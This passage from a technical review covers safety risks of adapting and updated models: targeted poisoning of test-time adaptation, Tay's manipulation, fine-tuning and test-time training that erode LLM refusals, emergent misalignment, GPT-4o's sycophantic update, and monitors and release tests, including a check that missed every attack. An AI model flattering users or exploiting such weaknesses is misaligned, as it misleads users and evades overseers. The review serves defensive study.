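Average accuracy may not reveal a more selective attack. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the model to mislabel only images that carry a particular mark, such as a small patch on an object. The attacker knows the public starting model but not the adaptation method, and can't see other users' images. Across three datasets and five adaptation methods, including Tent, EATA and SAR, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to between 67% and 97% of marked images, compared with less than 4% without the attack.

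This attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that the median mainly makes effective malicious images harder to calculate, a difficulty their attacker avoids. The result isn't directly comparable with the earlier MedBN tests, in which the victim's image carried no mark, but it shows that a defence can do well against a very knowledgeable attacker and still fail against one with less access. CoTTA's averaged teacher initially held the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images raised it to about 41%.

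The selective attack works only if someone has marked the images it targets and those images are in the same batch as the attacker's. A service could keep them apart by never mixing different users' images in a batch, but its batches would be smaller and less varied. Adapting a separate copy of the model on each user's device would also stop users from affecting each other's models, but only if the copies never feed back into a shared model. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents a threat model for federated personalisation, in which devices adapt to their own users within a shared training scheme.

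All of these experiments used benchmarks, so they show what attackers could do to an adapting vision model, not how often anyone tries.

### Tay

Hostile users have manipulated at least one public product that its maker described as learning from them. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Two days after the release, the Microsoft vice president Peter Lee apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He said some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

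There is only weak public evidence that users taught Tay to be racist, though many accounts of the case say they did and Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Many of the offensive posts were users' own words, because users had discovered that Tay would repeat a message when told to, which requires no learning. Tay also wrote some offensive replies that nobody had dictated. These could have come from changed weights, from stored phrases that it reused, or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it, and readers cannot tell which from Lee's post.

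Tay therefore shows how quickly hostile users can organise against a public chatbot, but it is not a documented case of poisoned weights. The difference matters because Microsoft could disable an echo command or delete bad memory entries, but if the weights had changed, it would have to roll the model back to an earlier version.

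## Loss of safety behaviour when a language model is updated

An update can make a language model less safe even when nobody is attacking it. Developers train models to behave safely, such as by refusing to help with crimes and not encouraging self-harm. Later updates change the same weights that produce this behaviour, so training a model on something harmless, such as school mathematics, can weaken its refusals. The damage is easy to miss because the model may still answer ordinary questions as before.

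### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the fine-tuning loss as

−Σ ln p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the desired answer and Δθ is the change in the weights. If the examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in this loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

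Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, so the logit for refusing is 4.6 above the logit for helping. Suppose also that training on mathematics problems, whose answers all begin by helping, raises the logit for helping by 2 on all requests. The gap falls to 2.6, and the model helps with the harmful request 7% of the time instead of 1%. On an ordinary question, the rate of helping rises from 99% to 99.9%, so a test of ordinary questions would show no problem.

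*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several explanations for why refusals are so fragile. Some work suggests that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, or only a small share of the parameters. Other work suggests that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards behaviour learned during its much larger pretraining.

Qi and colleagues gave the first evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The ratings rose after harmless training, though less than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the causes are catastrophic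 forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

Newer models show the same problem. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The models complied with 0.3% to 8.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 10.7% to 29.0% afterwards. The increase is clear for a Phi model and two Llama models, but doubtful for two Qwen models because their rates before fine-tuning vary between 3% and 19% across the paper's tests.

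The training also made four of the five models less accurate at mathematics, in one case lowering accuracy from 89.2% to 74.1%. A careful developer would have rejected those models before testing their safety. The experiment therefore shows what a badly tuned update can do, and a typical update may do less harm.

The loss of safety also depends on which examples the model is trained on. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work which found that safety degraded after training on harmless examples selected because their internal representations or gradients resembled those of harmful ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) selected harmless recordings with a similar filter, and training on them raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. That result is a worst case because an operator would not normally select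 data this way, but a narrow stream of user data could happen to contain many such examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to the task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The second figure is the better estimate of how widespread the change was.

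When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. This result better fits the explanation that the model infers from its training data what kind of author it is imitating. Flawed code offered without a warning suggests a careless or malicious author, while flawed code in a security course suggests a teacher. The other explanation is that gradient steps that improve the narrow task also happen to disturb unrelated behaviour, but then the same code should do similar damage whatever its stated purpose.

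*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a set of directions in the model's internal signals that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the signals throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. The narrow training therefore seems to strengthen a tendency the model already had.

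The effect also occurs in larger models and with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model's internal signals towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Further training on harmless data may not fully repair a model either. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), such training lowered a reply's misalignment score from 95 to 55, but the reply was still judgmental and stereotyped. If an operator finds such a change, it is therefore safer to restore the earlier model than to try to correct the fault with more training.

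*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and comparing each model with one fine-tuned on matched harmless data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment varies between questions, and that a model's internal signals before narrow training can partly predict its scores afterwards. Such predictions might help developers decide which questions to retest first.

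These results matter for online fine-tuning because its data are often narrow. A coding assistant trained on the edits its users accept will learn from some insecure code. The rates in these experiments don't carry over to such an assistant, though, because the experiments deliberately trained on flawed material, while the assistant will also see a lot of good code.

### Adapting to a single request

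Test-time training makes much smaller changes than ordinary fine-tuning, and the system usually discards them after one answer. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether even these changes weaken refusals. In the part of the study without an attacker, the system took a few gradient steps on the next-token loss of a plainly worded harmful request before responding to it. The researchers collected ten answers to each of 50 requests and counted a request as a failure if at least one answer was harmful.

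This measure is strict, because a model that complies 1% of the time fails on about 10% of requests if its answers are independent. But it suits a service whose users can ask again.

Antonelli and colleagues report that the average failure rate of seven models rose from 4% to 17% when the system trained a LoRA adapter. The table shows the underlying failure rates in per cent.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
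|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The 17% is the average of each model's highest rate after an update, whichever number of steps produced it. No single number of steps gives an average above 13%. Choosing the highest of four results exaggerates the effect. If a model's true rate stayed at 4% and the four results were independent, the highest would average about 7% by chance.

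Chance can't explain all of the results, though. Qwen2.5 7B failed on one of the 50 requests before the update and on 19 after one step. A second benchmark of 100 requests showed a similar pattern, with the average failure rate rising from 4.7% to 19.6% after one step and then falling with more steps.

The two largest models barely changed. Llama 3 70B's highest failure rate was only two requests above its starting rate, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its starting rate. Antonelli and colleagues adapted the settings for these models from smaller ones, so better-chosen settings might have a larger effect. They also tuned Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, and neither model gave a harmful answer after 5 or 10 steps on the plain request. For Qwen3 8B, this is weak evidence that the service is safer, since the model's failure rate with the researchers' own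 software was only 2% at those step counts.

A few steps of this kind of training can weaken refusals in some small models, but the evidence doesn't support an effect as general as the average implies. An operator can't assume that a particular model is unaffected or that the 17% figure applies to it.

Garbled answers made these measurements harder. A model that trains repeatedly on one short text can overfit and repeat the text or write nonsense. This output contains no harmful information, but it may begin with an agreeable phrase or repeat the request, and an automatic judge that relies on these cues wrongly classifies it as compliance. Antonelli and colleagues gave their judge, Llama 3 70B, 50 garbled outputs from across the study, and it classified all 50 as harmful. Adding them to 300 ordinary examples reduced the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%.

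Simple rules, such as checking for excessive repetition, caught 45 of the 50 garbled answers. A second language model that checked whether each answer was meaningful caught all 50. The failure rates in the table include the model's check and count garbled answers as safe. Part of the decline in failure rates after more steps may therefore come from garbled answers rather than restored refusals.

Hostile users can exploit updates like these to make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found this for chat services that keep learning during a conversation.

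### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on user feedback can damage behaviour that refusal tests don't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model pursuing human approval above all else. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

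OpenAI trains such updates partly with reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. In its second account, OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

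Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the honest answer scores 0.90 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights change to 40% and 60%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

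The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

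The live comparison was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the new training signal. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model that encourages an ordinary user's bad decision can pass them.

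OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect a very large number of them.

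OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes the ratings signal and measures the difference.

### Penalties guided by estimated risk

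A developer can limit the damage by penalising updates that move a model's answers far from those of the original. A strong penalty protects refusals but also slows learning. Goel and colleagues therefore adjust its strength according to how risky each batch of training data appears:

loss = (1 − β) · task loss + β · KL divergence, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s.

The penalty is the KL divergence from the original model, and s is the estimated risk, from 0 to 1. For a batch of safe examples (s = 0), the task loss has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty 0.1. For a clearly harmful batch (s = 1), the task loss has a weight of 0.1 and the penalty 0.9.

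The system can estimate the risk with a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal signals after the model has processed a request but before it answers. Alternatively, a second language model can rate the answers from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 becomes a risk of 0.75, which gives the penalty a weight of 0.7.

Goel and colleagues tested the method on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests to about 97% in all five models, while the risk-guided penalty kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. A fixed penalty that mainly protects the first few tokens of each answer worked nearly as well, keeping compliance between 4.3% and 14.0%.

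The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after training on harmless mathematics problems, which is closer to what most developers do.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed penalty | Risk-guided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 29.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
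| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

The risk-guided penalty protected the two Llama models well, but Phi still became much less safe than before training. The Qwen models' starting rates are too uncertain to tell whether those models became less safe. For four of the five models, the risk-guided penalty improved on the fixed penalty by only about 0.3 to 3.3 points. This is unsurprising, because the risk estimator should rate mathematics problems as safe and leave the penalty near its minimum, so estimating risk helps least when harmless data cause the damage.

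The risk-guided penalty's effect on performance depends on the task. In mathematics, models trained with the penalty scored about 3 to 5 points higher than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the penalty also limited the harm from poor training settings. On general instructions with a few harmful examples mixed in, the penalty lowered the models' win rate by 1 to 6 points in 21 of 25 comparisons.

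The version with a second language model took 17.5% longer to train, while the version with the classifier took no extra time. Both roughly doubled peak memory, because the system needs the original model's outputs for comparison. Calculating these outputs in advance reduced the extra memory to between 5% and 25%, but storing them for 300 long examples would take about 74 GB. A service that learns from live messages can't calculate the outputs in advance, because it doesn't have the messages yet.

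*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which corrects the adapter after training instead. It subtracts the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and uses the difference to define a safe set of directions. If an adapter's changes fit these directions poorly, the method projects the changes onto them. This needs no further data or training, but the developer must have both versions of the weights, and the projection can remove part of what the adapter learned.

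### Screening the data and retesting the model

An operator can also screen data before the model learns from them. A filter for harmful content works best against deliberate misuse. When Feng and colleagues applied an existing safety filter to incoming messages, it flagged every hostile conversation before the final harmful request. How practical such a filter is depends on how many innocent conversations it also flags. It would not remove ordinary mathematics problems, although training on them can weaken a model's refusals.

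Another option is to let the model answer a suspicious message but update the model on different text. In Feng and colleagues' tests, updating on the original text increased the share of harmful goals achieved in at least one of ten answers by 16 to 31 percentage points. With replacement text, the share stayed within 11 points of its level without updates. Replacing the text removes most of the added risk, but the model no longer adapts to what the user wrote, which was the reason for updating it.

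Since neither penalties nor filters are fully reliable, the operator needs to rerun safety tests on the updated model. The tests should use the same system prompt as the live service, because Qi and colleagues found that a model's safety varied with the prompt even before fine-tuning. The operator should also ask each question several times and check for garbled answers.

An updated model should be tested on both harmful and harmless requests. Two steps of training on the request itself cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 30% to 10%, but raised its failure rate on matching harmful requests from 0% to 24%. A team that measured only unnecessary refusals would have seen an improvement, but the model had become more compliant in general and no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

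Full retesting is practical for a model that changes every few weeks, but much harder for a service that keeps a separate adapter for each conversation. Repeating Antonelli and colleagues' test, which uses 50 requests with ten answers each, would require generating and judging 500 answers after every update.

Antonelli and colleagues proposed a check that takes fewer resources, which measures whether an update has made a private set of harmful answers more probable. In their tests on four models, it caught every harmful update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. They warned that it would probably not withstand attackers who adapted to it. Feng and colleagues then found that it missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B in their own tests, so it can't replace testing the model's answers.

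## Checking an update: monitoring without labels, release tests and rollback

An operator of a changing model needs to know whether the model in service is still good enough, and whether a proposed new version is at least as good as the one it would replace. The answers can differ, because a new driving model may be more accurate than its predecessor in snow while both are too inaccurate to use, and a version slightly worse than the last may still be good enough. Checking the model in service requires current data, which usually has no labels. Comparing two versions is easier to plan because the operator can collect labels before the release, but detecting a small difference requires a very large number of labels.

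### Testing by betting

Checking a model every day creates a statistical problem. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated on 20 independent days, has a 64% chance of raising at least one. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets:

1. Before deployment, the operator runs the source model on unlabelled images from the original conditions and records the entropy of each prediction.
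2. For each new image, the system calculates u, the share of the recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.
3. The system starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each image. The bet ε lies between −2 and 2. The system learns it from earlier images and must fix it before it calculates the new u.

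With ε = 1, a u of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a u of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 whatever the bet, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If fog raises u to 0.8 on every image, the same bet multiplies the wealth by 1.3 each time, and the wealth passes 20 after 12 images.

The method, called POEM, also uses the bets to guide adaptation. It adjusts the normalisation layers so that the entropies match the recorded ones, whereas Tent keeps lowering the entropy. On ordinary ImageNet images, the bets stayed near zero and the model barely changed. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with images arriving one at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%. EATA reached 64.1%. On a ResNet-50, POEM's lead over EATA was only 0.3 points.

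The test can raise a false alarm because entropy can change when accuracy does not. It detected even the mildest change in brightness, which may do little harm. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that label shift alone can trigger it, as when a car moves onto a motorway where most objects are vehicles that its model classifies easily. The test can also miss wrong predictions, because the wealth stops growing once POEM has brought the entropies back to normal, whether or not the predictions are right.

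### Estimating errors from uncertainty

A monitor can instead test directly for a rise in errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this with labelled data. Their system raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error since deployment > upper bound on the original error + tolerance.

Suppose the original error is at most 10% and the operator tolerates 5 points more. If the average error since deployment is estimated at 20%, give or take 4 points, the lower bound is 16%, which is above the 15% limit, so the system raises an alarm. The lower bound is designed to hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it as often as they like.

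The bound applies to the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. If a model has had an error of 5% for 900 batches and the error then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 900 batches to reach 15%. Even if the error jumps to 100%, it takes about 106 batches. An operator could shorten this delay by restarting the average regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

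Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended this method to adapting models without labels. Their system treats a prediction as suspect if its uncertainty (1 minus the highest class probability) is above a threshold. For the error rate, their bound amounts to

error in service ≥ share of suspect predictions in service − share of predictions that were suspect but correct on the original data.

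For example, suppose 10% of predictions on the original data were suspect (6% wrong and 4% correct). If 30% of predictions in service are suspect, the system estimates an error rate of at least 30 − 4 = 26%.

This assumes that most suspect predictions are still errors. Suppose fog makes the model uncertain about many inputs that it still gets right, so that 20% of all predictions are suspect but correct and 10% are suspect and wrong. If the model also makes confident errors on 2% of inputs, its true error is 12%, less than half of the estimate. The bound holds only if the share of suspect but correct predictions is no larger than its original value (4%) plus the share of confident errors (2%). In this example it is 20%, well above the 6% limit. An operator can't check this condition without labels for data seen in service.

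Adaptation changes the model's uncertainties. Tent makes a model more confident, so a fixed threshold would catch fewer and fewer predictions. The system therefore keeps 1,000 labelled examples from the original conditions, runs the adapted model on them and moves the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This adds computation and, as with replay, privacy may rule out storing the examples. If an operator can store them, it can also use them to measure forgetting directly.

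Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods, including Tent, CoTTA and SAR. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps under severe noise for every method. It raised no alarm on clean images, or on satellite images whose error rose but remained within the tolerance. When they made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate, the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. A collapsed model can be very confident, but the monitor probably still detects the collapse because the model also fails on the stored examples, so the system lowers the threshold until it treats nearly every prediction as suspect.

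The choice of uncertainty measure matters. For two methods that adapt only the final layer, the bound was too loose to detect a severe shift, so the researchers had to replace uncertainty with the distance to the nearest typical embedding. The key assumption failed throughout the test for the unadapted source model under severe noise.

The statistical guarantee also covers only false alarms, whose total probability is at most 20% in these experiments, and sets no limit on missed failures. In a pure concept shift, for example, the share of suspect predictions stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm. The researchers warn that even the ordinary delay may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

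### When a model monitors itself

A betting test can also compare each new error with the model's own earlier errors. Its guarantee then depends on exchangeability, meaning that the errors were equally likely to arrive in any order. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when a forecasting model uses the same feedback to adapt and to monitor itself.

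Their models forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and make a new forecast at every step. Consecutive forecasts therefore share 95 of their 96 target values. If a model forecast only the next three hours, every hour, one odd reading at 3 pm would affect the errors of the forecasts made at noon, 1 pm and 2 pm. A betting test would count the three high errors as three pieces of evidence, although they all came from one reading.

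To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed and counted how many of 60 runs raised a false alarm. If the guarantee held, the expected number would be at most 3. The ranges come from repeating the test with different random tie-breaking.

| Forecaster | Separate target values for each forecast | Shared target values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the true values | 2–3 | 58–59 |
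| Adapting | 1–2 | 54–55 |

Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for the fixed forecaster. For the adapting forecaster, it reduced false alarms but gave no guarantee. Scoring this rarely also makes the operator wait 96 times as long for the same number of scores.

Learning can break exchangeability even without shared values. In another simulation with no real change, 11 versions of the system learned the noise level of the data as they ran, and eight kept it fixed. While the noise estimate was settling, the scores rose gradually, and the test flagged this as a change in the data. All 11 versions raised false alarms in all 60 runs, while the other eight did so in one to three runs each. A longer warm-up before monitoring removed these alarms.

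The test raised an alarm in all 180 runs on five public data series covering electricity, weather and traffic. Under exchangeability, the expected number was at most 9. Real series change, so some of these alarms may have been justified. The test also raised an alarm on the errors of frozen models in all 45 runs, so adaptation wasn't the only cause.

Adaptation can also hide a real change from the monitor. When the researchers introduced a lasting change into 45 runs, a detector that used the frozen model's errors found it within 960 steps in 28 of them and raised no alarms in matching runs without the change. The same detector found it in none of the runs when it used the adapting model's errors, because that model had already adapted to the change. The operator may want this adaptation but still needs to know that conditions have changed. Keeping the frozen source model running for comparison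 is therefore worth the extra computation where the operator has the capacity. The comparison would also have shown that adaptation was reducing accuracy, since under realistic feedback the adapting model was less accurate than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

These experiments used forecasts whose true values arrive later, so their numbers don't apply to unlabelled images. But the monitors of Bar and colleagues and Schirmer and colleagues also assume independent inputs, and one unusual scene in a video can produce 30 nearly identical scores in a second. Before relying on such a monitor, an operator should run it on recorded normal data in the original order and count the false alarms.

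### How many labels a comparison needs

The usual way to compare two versions is to run both on a fixed set of labelled cases. This can reveal forgetting that wouldn't show up in current data. But the set becomes outdated, and repeated use makes its results misleading. If 20 versions are all 90% accurate and make independent errors on 1,000 test cases, the best of them will score about 91.8% by luck. A developer who always releases the highest scorer can mistake this luck for improvement, so a second set of fresh cases is needed to check whether the improvement is real.

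Small differences need many cases. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of cases per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 95% from 94%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1039/0.0001, or about 8,100 labelled cases per version. A hospital department that reads 200 X-rays a day would need nearly 12 weeks to collect both samples. Detecting a loss of a tenth of a point would take about 750,000 cases per version. Nobody can run such a test for every small update, and certainly not for a model that changes with every batch.

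Running both versions on the same cases takes far fewer cases. Suppose the new version corrects 1% of all answers and turns 2% from right to wrong, so its accuracy falls by one point. The variance comes only from the 3% of cases where exactly one version is right, and the calculation becomes 7.84 × (0.03 − 0.01²)/0.01², or about 2,300 cases in total. In a yes-or-no task, only about 70 of these need labels, because when the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong. These labels show which version is better but not how accurate either one is.

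### Silent running, staged release and rollback

An operator can get such paired cases by running the new version alongside the old one on live inputs and sending users only the old version's answers. This roughly doubles the computation, but it tests the new version on current data without exposing users to its errors.

Silent running can also show, without any labels, the most accuracy an update could have lost. If the two versions give different answers on 0.3% of inputs, the new one's accuracy across all the inputs can't be more than 0.3 percentage points lower. This limit is less useful for a chatbot, whose wording changes almost every time. Silent running can't show how users would respond to the new answers, or whether they would come to rely on them too much. If treatment followed the old version's advice, the recorded outcomes can be misleading for both versions.

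In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Small stages limit the harm but can miss rare faults. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a dangerous fault affects 1 in 10,000 requests. If 1% of requests go to the new version for one day, there is a 37% chance that the fault won't occur. If no faults appear in those 10,000 requests, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear, which for the hospital readmission model means at least a month.

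Staged release works best with a locked model. If the model keeps adapting during the release, the version that reaches all users is no longer the one the first group tried. Copies that adapt to different users also diverge, so good results from one copy are weak evidence about another.

If the release goes badly, the operator needs to roll the system back to an earlier version. Restoring the weights alone may not be enough. An adapting system can also hold running normalisation statistics, stored images, class averages and thresholds, and the restored weights may work badly with newer values of these. The operator therefore has to save the weights and all of this other state together, along with the software and any system prompt.

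An operator must also keep old versions for longer than it takes to discover a fault. If a system saves its state every hour and keeps only the last five copies, poisoned data that go unnoticed for ten hours may have damaged every copy. Rollback can also take time even when the operator knows which version to restore, as when OpenAI took about a day to return to the earlier GPT-4o.

A rollback doesn't undo harm, and it may leave damaged data behind. If the faulty version collected the ratings or labels for the next update, the fault can return through training. If the update was a response to a distribution shift, the older version may also perform poorly under current conditions. Operators should therefore test the older version on recent data, and decide which measurements will trigger a rollback, before an emergency.

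### Gradual decline through approved updates

A release test usually allows a new version to be slightly worse than the old one, because no test can prove that two versions perform exactly the same. These losses can add up. If each version is allowed to be one point less accurate than the last, ten approvals can lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in simulated updates to medical software.

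Performance can decline over successive updates even if each update must improve some measure. In one study, an update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them rose. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

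Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern over 200 rounds. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table shows the average sensitivity, in per cent, of the version in service at the end.

| Approval policy | Slow decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 |
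| Compare with the latest version only | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Compare with the first version only | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Comparing an update only with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation it let a much-improved product lose part of its gains. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both. In the one-point example, this rule would keep accuracy from falling more than one point below the best approved version, if the tests were correct.

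However, a manufacturer that proposes 20 bad updates can expect one of them to pass a test with a 5% error rate. The policy in the last row therefore also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and the policy recovers that part once the test is old enough. A variant gains extra budget whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous best.

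This caution delays good updates. When the simulated manufacturer retrained a model on a growing dataset, nearly every update helped. Approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the whole run, compared with 82.5% for the cautious policy, although both ended at about 95%. The protection also needed a lot of labelled data. In the slow-decline simulation, the first round used 200 new cases and each later round used ten more than the one before, for a total of about 239,000.

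The policies also assume that the ranking of versions stays reasonably stable. In another simulation, each proposed version was worse on average than the current one but better at certain times. The cautious policy approved some of these versions at the wrong moment, and its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same objection to the earlier method, whose guarantee requires data from one unchanging distribution. This is a serious limitation because distribution shift is a main reason to update a model. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an automatic policy approve updates for a couple of years at a time, with a thorough review by human experts in between.

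### New errors in a better model

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old version got right. Researchers call these failures negative flips. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the new one corrects 60 errors but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct cases that the new model gets wrong, which here is 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

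New errors are particularly harmful when people have learned when to trust the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a model is reliable for elderly patients. If an updated model is more accurate overall but fails on those patients, she could make worse decisions.

They tested this in a game in which paid participants classified objects as defective or not. A participant could accept the computer's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer for no reward. The computer was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. To make money, participants had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

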